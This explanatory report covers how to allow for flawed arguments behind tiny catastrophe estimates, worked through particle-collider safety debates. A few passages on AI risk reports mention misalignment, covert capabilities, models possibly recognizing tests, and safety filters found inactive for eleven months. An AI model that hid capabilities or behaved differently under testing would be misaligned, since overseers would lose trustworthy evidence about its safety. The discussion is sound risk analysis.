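# The chance that the argument is wrong: tiny risk estimates, from particle colliders to AI

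## What a very small risk figure takes for granted

Risk analysts sometimes have to estimate the probability of a disaster that no one has ever witnessed. Astronomers do this for the impact of a large asteroid, and physicists have done it for the destruction of the Earth by a particle collider. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish their own assessments of whether their systems could contribute to a catastrophe. The answers tend to be very small numbers, or words such as "very low", and people rely on them when deciding whether to go ahead.

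Suppose a team of experts carefully studies one such disaster and concludes that its probability is one in a billion, and a reader finds no mistake in the work. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider it naive for her to assign the disaster that same probability. The figure is the probability of the disaster if the team's reasoning is sound, and nobody has estimated how likely the reasoning is to be sound. Among a billion arguments that look sound, surely many have a hidden flaw.

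The team could try to fix this by adding a chapter on how it might be wrong. That would help up to a point. For example, the experts might prove a doubtful step in two separate ways, so that the step still holds if one proof is wrong. But the new chapter is another argument that could be wrong, and someone outside the team, usually the reader, has to allow for that.

### Why these figures rest on arguments

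An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. Her estimate can be off, but it is based on thousands of cases, and she can compare it with next year's fires to see how far off it was.

The rarer an event is, the longer the record needed to estimate its risk by counting. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb is that any rate above about 3/n can be excluded with 95% confidence. Three hundred years without the event therefore exclude a yearly chance above about one in a hundred. Excluding a yearly chance above one in a billion would take about three billion years without the event, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. A disaster that kills everyone poses a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record it.

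A new technology starts with no track record, though it soon begins to build one. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe arising from the model's own misbehavior was "very low but not negligible", but added that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use with no major incident. On their own, those weeks are weak evidence, because four weeks without a disaster cannot rule out even a one-in-two chance of disaster per week. They become stronger evidence only when combined with an argument about how many people used the model and how likely a serious fault was to appear in that time.

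Engineers have long worked under the same limitation. Those who warned against the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart, had no large statistical trials to point to. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and analysts have to extract them from experts' qualitative judgments. Refusing to use such rough figures doesn't avoid the decision when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

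So analysts arrive at a number by reasoning. For an asteroid, they take a general theory (gravity), build a model from the measured positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, and calculate their paths. For an AI system, the evidence is less exact and includes test results, staff surveys and somebody's judgment of what the system could do if it tried. In both cases, a weakness in any step weakens the final estimate.

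### A small vocabulary

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true. For example, the probability of missing a flight is higher given that the train to the airport is late than it is on an ordinary day. Mathematicians write the probability of X given A as P(X|A).

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a $20,000 car costs one order of magnitude more than a $2,000 bicycle. One in a million and one in a billion are three orders of magnitude apart, though both sound like "hardly ever". A gap of that size can determine whether a risk to billions of people is acceptable.

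Someone planning a Saturday picnic checks a weather app, which shows a 1% chance of rain. That 1% is a *model output*, the probability that an analysis reports. If X stands for the bad event, here rain, and A for "the argument is sound", the model output is P(X|A), the probability of X given that the argument is sound.

*Argument failure* means that the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is wrong in a way that matters to the estimate, as when the app is showing the forecast for a town of the same name two hundred miles away. The chance of this is the *argument-failure probability*, P(not-A). An error that doesn't matter to the estimate doesn't count. An app that gets the temperature wrong by half a degree, for example, has not failed as a guide to rain. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but Ord and colleagues still count it as adequate for many purposes, though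 hopeless for electron orbitals.

The *fallback probability*, P(X|not-A), is the chance of the bad event if the argument is unsound. Once the picnic planner learns that the app had the wrong town, she can rely only on how often it rains at home on a June day, perhaps 30% of the time. The *overall probability*, P(X), is the chance of rain she should believe in before she has checked the town, allowing for the app being right or wrong about it.

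People who first meet this idea often confuse the chance that an argument is wrong with the chance of the disaster itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which covers how courts should treat hazardous experiments, comes close to doing this. It correctly observes that a very low probability of disaster "lacks robustness", because the chance that the figure is wrong is much larger than the figure. It then treats the chance of a flawed assessment as most of the upper limit on the risk. This can only be an upper limit, because an experiment may be safe even if the assessment is flawed, just as Saturday may be dry even if a weather app has the wrong town.

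A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Parents make a small one when they decide that a ten-year-old may walk to school alone because there is one quiet road, a crossing guard and a phone in the child's bag. That case does not cover a walk to the lake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes much the same kind of argument. Its part on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims that their developers did not intend) rests on eight claims, which the company rates in words. For instance, it rates models as "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". The seventh claim is that the company's own list of dangers is sufficient. This is a judgment about the argument's own completeness, which no argument can fully establish from within. A section on limitations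 then lists ways the case might fail, including the possibility that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

In one episode from the same report, a safeguard failed on a large scale and, as far as anyone has found, no harm followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block dangerous biological content had been inactive for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate the company's models. Any assessment that relied on those filters had a false premise. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic had another model reread the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 of them. All but 62 came from the company's own staff or from deliberate exercises in attacking the system, and a manual review of those 62 found no clearly worrying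 misuse. The company nevertheless concluded that other, still unknown problems of this kind were now more likely to exist, which in the terms above means a higher probability of argument failure, and it raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

The last term is *crux*, a point of disagreement that, if settled, would remove much of the difference between two estimates. If two friends disagree about whether to cancel a picnic, and checking which town their weather app is showing settles the matter, then the crux was which town the forecast was for.

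### Which way doubt pushes

A *model-based estimate* takes its risk figure directly from an explicit argument, calculation or chain of premises. A *skeptical estimate* comes from someone who discounts the model output and moves toward the fallback probability. "Skeptical" here means doubtful of the argument, whichever way it points, whereas in debates about AI a "skeptic" is normally someone who thinks the danger is small. A person who distrusts a calculated risk of one in a billion will therefore end up more worried than the people who calculated it.

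Doubt about the analysis behind a very small risk figure is a reason to raise the figure, even though a mistake could have made it too high as well as too low. The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) explains why in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, using an imaginary election. A forecasting model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and nothing else is known about the race. Without the model, the sensible figure would be 50%. Only strong information can justify moving from 50% to near-certainty, so the less we trust the model, the closer our estimate should be to 50%. Alexander adds that if the same figure came from a man who had hallucinated an angel, nobody would accept it on the ground that the angel was as likely to have erred in one direction as in the other.

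The direction of the correction therefore depends on whether the model's output is above or below the fallback. With a fallback of 30%, doubts about the weather app raise a forecast of 1%, lower a forecast of 99%, and leave a forecast of 30% unchanged. Doubts leave lottery odds unchanged too. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion. Alexander sees no reason to raise that estimate for the possibility that he has misunderstood the lottery, because even a crooked draw is no more likely to favor Bob than anyone else. A tiny probability is suspect when only a fallible argument keeps it far from what one would otherwise believe, not merely because it is tiny.

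The 2016 American presidential election is a real example. In the last days of the campaign, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 98–99%. FiveThirtyEight, with access to much the same polls, put it at 60–70%. The Princeton article acknowledged that a more conservative assumption would lower its figure to about 95%, and that win probabilities above 90% are difficult to estimate at all. Clinton lost. That doesn't prove the Princeton forecast wrong, since events with a chance of 1–2% do happen, but her loss was some 15 to 40 times more probable on FiveThirtyEight's figure than on Princeton's. Doubt that lowers a very high probability also raises the very low probability of the opposite outcome, so lowering Clinton's chance of winning from 99% to 95% raises her chance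 of losing from 1% to 5%.

Raising a tiny risk estimate takes much less doubt about the argument behind it than substantially lowering a large one, at least for the figures that come up in debates over catastrophe. A trace of doubt can multiply an estimate of one in a billion many times over. But someone might accept that an argument, if sound, implies a 20% chance of catastrophe, and think the chance is negligible otherwise. To lower her own estimate to 0.1%, she would have to reject the argument almost outright, giving it only one chance in 200 of being sound.

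### Two kinds of disagreement about AI

AI developers mostly state their conclusions about risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's deployed models might act against their developers' intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe, and calls it "very low, but not fully negligible". A phrase like this could cover several orders of magnitude. It could also describe either the output of a risk model or an overall probability that already allows for the writers' own mistakes, and a reviewer who wants to object has to guess which.

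Reviewers can also reject an argument but accept its conclusion. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff, and wrote that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the claim. It agreed because its own tests and other later evidence supported it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November on the company's next report, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. This time METR disagreed about a fact within the argument, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

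Disagreements among forecasters are harder to interpret, because their totals do differ. When one group puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 0.12%, the second group may reject particular premises, such as how soon AI will surpass human abilities. Or it may find each premise tolerable but distrust long chains of reasoning about unprecedented events. The first group may also have discounted its own estimate, so that its argument taken at face value would give a figure above 20%. The evidence that could bring the groups together depends on which of these is true. Better measurements of AI systems could help with a dispute about premises, but they would do little for someone who doubts the whole style of argument. That person would rather know how often arguments of that style have been right.

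## The formula, and the bound it really gives

In April 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to switch on a new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Toby Ord complained in a blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, that the official odds of a disaster there held only if the physics behind them was correct, and the machine was built to learn more about that physics. He wrote that the real chance was impossible to calculate precisely but clearly higher. Anders Sandberg, soon to be his co-author, called the point simple but important in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), but added that it was not clear what the right kind of estimate would be. The formula in their joint paper with Rafaela Hillerbrand partly answers that question by showing which numbers a reader needs besides the one the analysts report,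 and how to combine them.

### Deriving it

The picnic planner's weather app shows a 1% chance of rain, and the chance on an ordinary June day at home is 30%. Suppose the app has the wrong town one time in twenty. Over 2,000 such Saturdays, it has the right town on 1,900, and it rains on 1% of those, or 19. It has the wrong town on the other 100, and it rains on 30% of those, or 30. So it rains on 49 of the 2,000 Saturdays, or 2.45%.

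The general derivation follows the same path. An argument is either sound (A) or unsound (not-A), so every way in which the catastrophe X could happen belongs to exactly one of two groups. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and the argument is unsound. The groups don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The model output, P(X|A), is the share of the A cases in which X happens. Multiplying it by P(A) therefore gives P(X and A), just as taking 1% of 1,900 Saturdays gives 19. The same goes for the unsound cases. Putting both products into the sum gives the formula:

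**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)**

This formula is the law of total probability. It follows from the axioms of probability, so people who accept those axioms can disagree only about the values to put into it. Since P(A) is 1 minus P(not-A), there are three numbers to find: the model output, the argument-failure probability and the fallback probability. A risk report normally includes the first.

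Ord and colleagues also illustrate the formula with a square that represents the analysts' view, mostly white with a black area for the catastrophe. To allow for the argument being wrong, they squeeze the square sideways and fill the gap with a grey strip. The strip's width is the probability that the argument is wrong, and the amount of risk within it is unknown.

Sandberg's blog post uses an example, which he credits to Peter Taylor, to show why the grey strip is awkward. An urn holds ten black balls and ten white ones, so the chance of drawing a white one is one half. Then a demon tampers with the urn. He may have added white balls, red balls or frogs, so we can no longer even list what might come out. The formula handles this by putting everything the demon could have done into not-A. The fallback probability then has to cover possibilities that nobody has listed, which makes it the hardest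 of the three numbers to set.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord and colleagues work through an example with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, and the reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. She also thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that at one in a thousand as well. Then:

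- sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999 = 0.000000000999
- unsound argument: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- overall probability: 0.000001000999

The overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Neither of the reader's two numbers is alarmist. Judging by retraction rates in scientific journals, one in a thousand is, if anything, too low for the chance of a serious flaw.

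Nearly all of this risk comes from the second line. If the catastrophe happened, the probability that the argument had been unsound would be 0.000001 divided by 0.000001000999, or about 99.9%, so a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The effect is milder for the picnic planner, whose app had the wrong town on 30 of her 49 wet Saturdays, or about 61%.

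It also follows that improving the calculation can be almost useless. If the team refines its model until the figure falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the reader's overall probability drops by about a tenth of one percent. If the team instead persuades her that its argument is half as likely to be flawed as she had thought, her overall probability falls by nearly half. Past a certain point, the team would do more good by checking its argument than by making the reported number smaller.

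Some teams conclude in their reports that a catastrophe is impossible. In the formula this means P(X|A) = 0, so the first line drops out and the overall probability is one in a million, hardly different from before. "Impossible" here means impossible if everything the team believes is true. Ord's blog post gives the example of physicists in the 1880s, who took Newtonian mechanics to be the ultimate theory. If asked for the chance that an experiment could curve space and time, they would have calculated zero, and the same for lasers and modern electronics.

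### The floor is a product

The first term of the formula cannot be negative. Dropping it therefore leaves a lower limit on the overall probability:

P(X) ≥ P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

A reader who has settled on an argument-failure probability and a fallback probability cannot consistently believe that the overall probability is lower than their product, however small a figure the analysts report.

People who confuse the chance of a flaw with the chance of a disaster leave out the fallback probability, and so usually set the floor too high. At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, Ord suggested that there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of an important flaw in the theories behind the LHC. Before the collider's launch, the American magazine *Reason* reported this as the chance of the end of the world, under the headline "A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung". The article now carries a correction.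 Ord had told its writer, Ronald Bailey, that the headline was inaccurate and that his overall estimate of disaster was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, those figures imply a fallback probability between one in ten and one in a thousand.

The science writer Michael Brooks was more careful in *black holes in the argument*, but he too left out the fallback probability. He said that CERN's figure of about one in a billion a year needed adjusting because one scientific paper in a thousand has fatal flaws. Readers given only those two numbers will probably take one in a thousand to be the new risk. The Kurzweil Library's *How do we know the LHC really is safe?* (2009) covers both the chance of a flawed argument and the fallback probability in a few lines, so even a short article has room for them.

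A reader named Randall made the correction in a comment on Bruce Schneier's blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009). Suppose he publishes a paper arguing that a pink unicorn will not impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong. It doesn't follow that he has a 0.01% chance of being impaled, because a flaw would mean only that the paper had failed to prove he was safe.

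The floor equals the argument-failure probability only when failure guarantees the catastrophe. The table gives the floor for several pairs of values, and the overall probability when the reported risk is one in a billion.

| Argument-failure probability | Fallback probability | Floor | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | certain | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
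| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | zero | zero | just under 1 in a billion |

Five of these rows have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument, but their floors range from one in a thousand to zero. Knowing how often arguments of a given kind fail therefore tells us very little about the overall probability if we have no idea what would follow from a failure. For a reported risk of one in a billion and a failure rate of one in a thousand, the overall probability could be anywhere from just under one in a billion to just over one in a thousand. The top of that range is a legitimate upper limit, and some safety engineers deliberately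 use it, but it is a mistake to treat it as a lower limit or as the overall probability itself.

The distinction also answers an objection that Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, raised at Ord's talk. According to Reason, he said, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." He can, if it is an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. There must be some chance of a flaw in the argument that boiling a kettle will not destroy the Earth. But kettles would almost certainly be harmless even if that argument were flawed, so the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw is negligible. Ord replied that his analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten the survival of humanity, but the formula allowed him to give a stronger answer.

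However, people can still put silly numbers into the formula. Another of Schneier's readers, Rob Adams, showed this with a parody. He announced that all matter is really pencil in its lowest energy state, and that a pencil dropped fast enough would convert the whole universe. He allowed one chance in 10,000 that the physicists' arguments against him were wrong and, if they were, one chance in ten that he was right. That makes a one-in-100,000 chance of 6 billion deaths. He put the expected toll "in the millions", though his own figures give 60,000. Multiplying the two probabilities is a sound method, but the one in ten makes the result absurd, because a mistake in the physicists' reasoning would give nobody a reason to believe his claim about pencils.

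Others on the same page were more pessimistic. One, who signed as JP, thought both factors were nearly impossible to determine, so no real analysis could be done. That is a fair warning against treating the lower bound as a measurement, but it doesn't justify taking the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. Anyone who does so is in effect assuming that the product of the two factors is far smaller than one in a billion, which is an unexamined judgment about the same two unknown numbers.

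New evidence can lower the floor. Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument narrows the grey strip, because both arguments would then have to fail. This is their reply to the worry that the situation is hopeless, since every argument might be flawed and the strip can never disappear. Two independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, both fail only one time in a million. If the fallback probability when both have failed is still one in a thousand, the floor falls from one in a million to one in a billion. A drop this large requires the arguments to be independent. If the second relies on much of the same physics and would fail in half of the cases in which the first does, adding it only halves the floor.

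### When the correction matters

A little algebra turns the formula into a form that shows how far the overall probability lies from the reported figure:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not-A) × [P(X|not-A) − P(X|A)]

The correction is the argument-failure probability times the gap between the fallback probability and the model output. Its size cannot exceed the argument-failure probability, because the gap between two probabilities is at most 1.

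A correction of a given size matters much more to a tiny estimate than to a larger one. Ord and colleagues contrast an estimate that goes from 0.001% to 0.002% with one that goes from 10% to 10.001%. To the nearest thousandth of a percent, both changes would result if the argument had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unsound and disaster were certain if it was. The correction doubles the first estimate, but nobody who found a 10% risk acceptable would reject it for an extra thousandth of a percent.

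This contrast depends on the argument-failure probability being small. When an argument has a substantial chance of being wrong, the correction can be large whatever the size of the risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster derives a 10% risk from an argument that she thinks has a 50% chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. Her overall estimate is then 5.5%. The earlier 10% example therefore shows only that slight doubts about moderate estimates are unimportant, not that serious doubts are.

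The correction to a tiny estimate is usually tiny in absolute terms, so whether it matters depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues think that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, since it amounts to a thousand expected deaths, while an additional one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not. A homeowner can multiply her estimate of the fire risk by a thousand and still reasonably do nothing about it.

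### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander reached the same idea two years later by considering ordinary beliefs. He distinguished the confidence that a model or argument assigns to a conclusion (confidence inside the argument) from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed (confidence outside the argument). In this report's notation, the first is P(X|A) and the second is P(X).

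His imaginary election shows how far apart the two can be. The model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, in which case she would give the incumbent a 50% chance. Her confidence outside the argument is then 0.99 × 0.999999999 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 99.5%. She is still nearly sure that the incumbent will win, but her probability of a defeat has risen from one in a billion to one in 200, which is five million times as high.

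The calculation can also run backward, to find how much she would have to trust the model to accept its figure. Suppose she wants her probability of a defeat to be at most twice the model's, or two in a billion. With a 50% fallback, the chance that the model is unsound must then also be at most two in a billion. She would have to believe that only about one in 500 million election models as good as this one is seriously wrong, and no forecaster has a record that could support that belief.

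Someone who is 99% sure that the model is sound should be 99.5% sure that the incumbent will win, because on a 50% fallback he wins half the time even if the model is unsound. She may instead conclude that she should be 99% sure, which is the counterpart of the common misstatement and would be right only if an unsound model meant certain defeat.

### Could the added uncertainty lower the risk?

Ord and colleagues anticipate an objection. A critic could say they have shown only that a risk is more uncertain than the report suggests, and that this uncertainty could as easily lower the risk as raise it.

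They concede the point for risk estimates in general. For very low ones, they reply, practically any value of the fallback probability will be higher than the model output, so the combined estimate goes up. (The sentence as printed has P(X|A) where it needs P(X|not-A). Since the meaning is clear from the context, this is a good example of an error that does not matter to an argument.)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and its mistakes are equally likely to have overstated or understated the risk by a factor of a thousand. The true figure is then equally likely to be one in a trillion or one in a million. The average of those two is about one in two million, 500 times the report's figure. Correcting an overstatement can lower the estimate by at most one in a billion, because a probability can't go below zero, but correcting an understatement can raise it by far more.

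Still, "practically any value" is a judgment about the world and does not follow from the formula. The judgment fails when the argument in doubt is also the only reason to take the danger seriously. For example, a new theory might predict an exotic particle, and a calculation within the theory might give that particle a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If the theory is wrong, the particle may not exist, and the probability of that disaster could be lower than one in a billion. Doubt about the theory would then lower the estimate.

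A commenter on Schneier's blog, corvi42, stated the condition in terms of rival theories. If all the reasonable alternatives to the theory in the report also give the event a tiny probability, then getting the theory wrong makes the event no more likely. But anyone relying on this first has to work out what the alternatives imply. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on the evidence about the fallback probability in each case.

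### Does the argument undermine itself?

If every argument might be flawed, so might the one in *Probing the Improbable*. Ord and colleagues entirely agree, and then calculate how much difference it makes. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that their own reasoning is so badly flawed that people ought to take safety reports at face value after all. In the earlier example, the reader would then believe one in a billion with 90% weight and one in a million with 10% weight:

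0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

The result is about one in ten million, which is a tenth of the figure their method gives but still a hundred times the report's. To bring the result within twice the report's figure, the reader would need to be about 99.9% sure that the method was wrong.

She might try to get there by repeating the step. If she doubts this last calculation with 90% weight as well, the figure falls to about one in 90 million, and a third round of doubt brings it to two in a billion. But three rounds at 90% leave the original reasoning with a weight of only one in a thousand, so together they amount to the same 99.9% doubt. Unless she is that sure that Ord and colleagues are wrong, she is counting a single doubt three times.

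The reply defends the paper's reasoning much better than its numbers. The formula is a theorem, and a critic would struggle to justify even a 90% chance that it is the wrong tool. But Ord and colleagues assumed the one-in-a-thousand fallback probability only for the sake of the example. A critic who accepts everything else but thinks one in a million is nearer the truth gets an overall probability of two in a billion, which is close to the report's own figure.

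## The safety debate over particle colliders

In 1999 two groups of physicists published upper limits on the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth. Over the next sixteen years other people found mistakes in the physicists' work, then in a paper that corrected it, and then in one of the critiques. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used colliders as their test case, and the history suits that purpose well because readers can see what each mistake was and how much it mattered.

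The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) is at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how its operators strip gold atoms of their electrons and send the nuclei both ways around a 2.4-mile ring, so that some collide head-on. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven from Walter Wagner, a former nuclear safety officer. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek brought up another exotic object, the strangelet, and called its creation "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he did not think strangelets would be aggressive. That same month *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

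### Three feared mechanisms

*Vacuum decay* could happen only if empty space is not in its state of lowest energy. Space might then be like very pure water, which can stay liquid below its freezing point until a jolt turns it to ice. In that case, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space, which would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

A *strangelet* is a small lump of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter also contains strange quarks, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb it and go on to the next. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), this process might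 leave a ball with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 meters.

Fear of a stable black hole became prominent with CERN's more powerful LHC. Gravity between particles is normally far too weak for a collider to make a black hole, but in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity would be stronger at short distances. Physicists expect a black hole that small to evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, the black hole might settle inside the Earth and consume the planet.

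### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists give much the same reply to all three fears. Cosmic rays are particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, and some carry far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, in response to the fear of vacuum decay.

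CERN's safety group later calculated, in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. (10²² is a 1 followed by 22 zeros.) That is equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC research programs. The Sun, which is much larger, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programs, and the stars of the visible universe about 10³¹.

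The products of collider and cosmic-ray collisions move at different speeds, which complicates the comparison. Collider beams meet head-on with equal and opposite momentum, so anything new they make could be almost at rest. A cosmic ray usually hits a nucleus that is standing still, and the products keep moving at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up against the next nuclei in its path, and a fast black hole with no electric charge would pass straight through the Earth. The Moon could therefore survive billions of years of cosmic rays even if slow strangelets were deadly.

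### Two in a billion a year

Dar and colleagues, who worked at CERN, noticed this loophole and looked for head-on collisions in nature. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide in space, and a strangelet produced this way could be slow. Interstellar gas would stop it within about five million years. It would eventually become part of a new star and destroy it in something like a supernova.

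Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues reasoned that strangelets could not be adding more than half as many again without somebody noticing. From this they worked back to the chance that a single collision makes a slow strangelet, which had to be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the yearly risk had to be below

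10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹

or two in a billion. They chose pessimistic assumptions at most steps, to make the limit safe.

They then wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, showed that this does not follow. A risk of two in a billion a year over 500 million years comes to one expected catastrophe, so the limit is compatible with the Earth probably being destroyed in that time. Kent found no fault with the arithmetic here; the mistake was in how they interpreted the result.

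### The Moon again

Brookhaven's director had meanwhile asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues reconsidered the lunar argument in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They thought it bizarre to suppose that collisions make strangelets only at the one speed that defeats that argument. On more natural assumptions, at least a few strangelets made on the Moon would have come to rest there. The strength of the resulting limit depends on which natural collisions are comparable to gold striking gold. The table shows their limits for a ten-year run, with the deaths that the revised limits would allow in a population of six billion.

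| Collisions taken to resemble RHIC's | Limit in first version | Limit in revised version | Expected deaths at revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at lower energy | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

If the danger arose only when nuclei as heavy as gold struck at RHIC's full energy, the Moon's survival gave no useful limit on the risk. The evidence is the same in every row, but the limits differ by a factor of up to 500,000 depending on which natural collisions count as similar to RHIC's.

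In their first version, the four physicists said the two weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those limits was 1 in 10,000, which for six billion people allows 600,000 expected deaths. Kent objected, and years later he guessed that they had been reassured by considering what would have happened to the Moon if a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain. In that case, cosmic rays would have made some ten thousand dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be extremely small. The Moon's survival therefore excludes a near-certain catastrophe, but not a much less likely one. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be just one, and the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of surviving.

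In the revised version, Jaffe and colleagues improved each limit by a factor of ten, dropped the reassuring phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They also acknowledged a loophole in the supernova argument, crediting Kent and Wagner for correspondence about it. A strangelet might last long enough to settle into the material around a collider and start growing there, yet decay long before it could drift into a new star. The supernova record would then provide no evidence about such a strangelet. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised report, and in April 2003 its website still offered the original.

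Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, concluded from such loopholes that no limit follows from observations alone, and that anyone who claims a risk is below some tiny number needs to be at least that sure of the assumptions used to derive it. *Probing the Improbable* made nearly the same argument eight years later and added a formula. Kent's rule is correct for guaranteed upper limits but too strict for the overall probability, because a false assumption would invalidate the proof of safety but would not by itself cause a disaster.

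Kent also made an error. In his paper on risk assessments, he had doubled the weakest of the revised limits, which he corrected in 2015 after Eric Johnson queried the figure. The error made no material difference to his argument.

### The survivors' view

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a different kind of gap. The Earth's long survival is poor evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because anyone who wonders how often they happen must live on a planet that still exists. Similarly, everyone at a regimental reunion survived the battle, however bloody it was. This bias is called an *observer selection effect*, and it arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

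Evidence about other bodies largely avoids the problem. No planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and people on Earth could have noticed if Neptune had. But a bubble of vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, destroying any observers as soon as they could see it. The published limit also looked strongest for this danger. Jaffe and colleagues had counted about 10⁴⁷ past collisions of iron nuclei from which a bubble could have reached us by now. Since none had, they put the chance of vacuum decay from the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

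Tegmark and Bostrom replaced this reasoning with an argument from the age of the Earth. If catastrophes wiped out regions of space frequently, few regions would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on early ones. The Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place no more than about once in a billion years. Taking from Jaffe and colleagues the claim that natural events would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders, they divided by a thousand:

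10⁻⁹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁻¹²

The yearly risk from accelerators was thus below one in a trillion, provided that both inputs were right.

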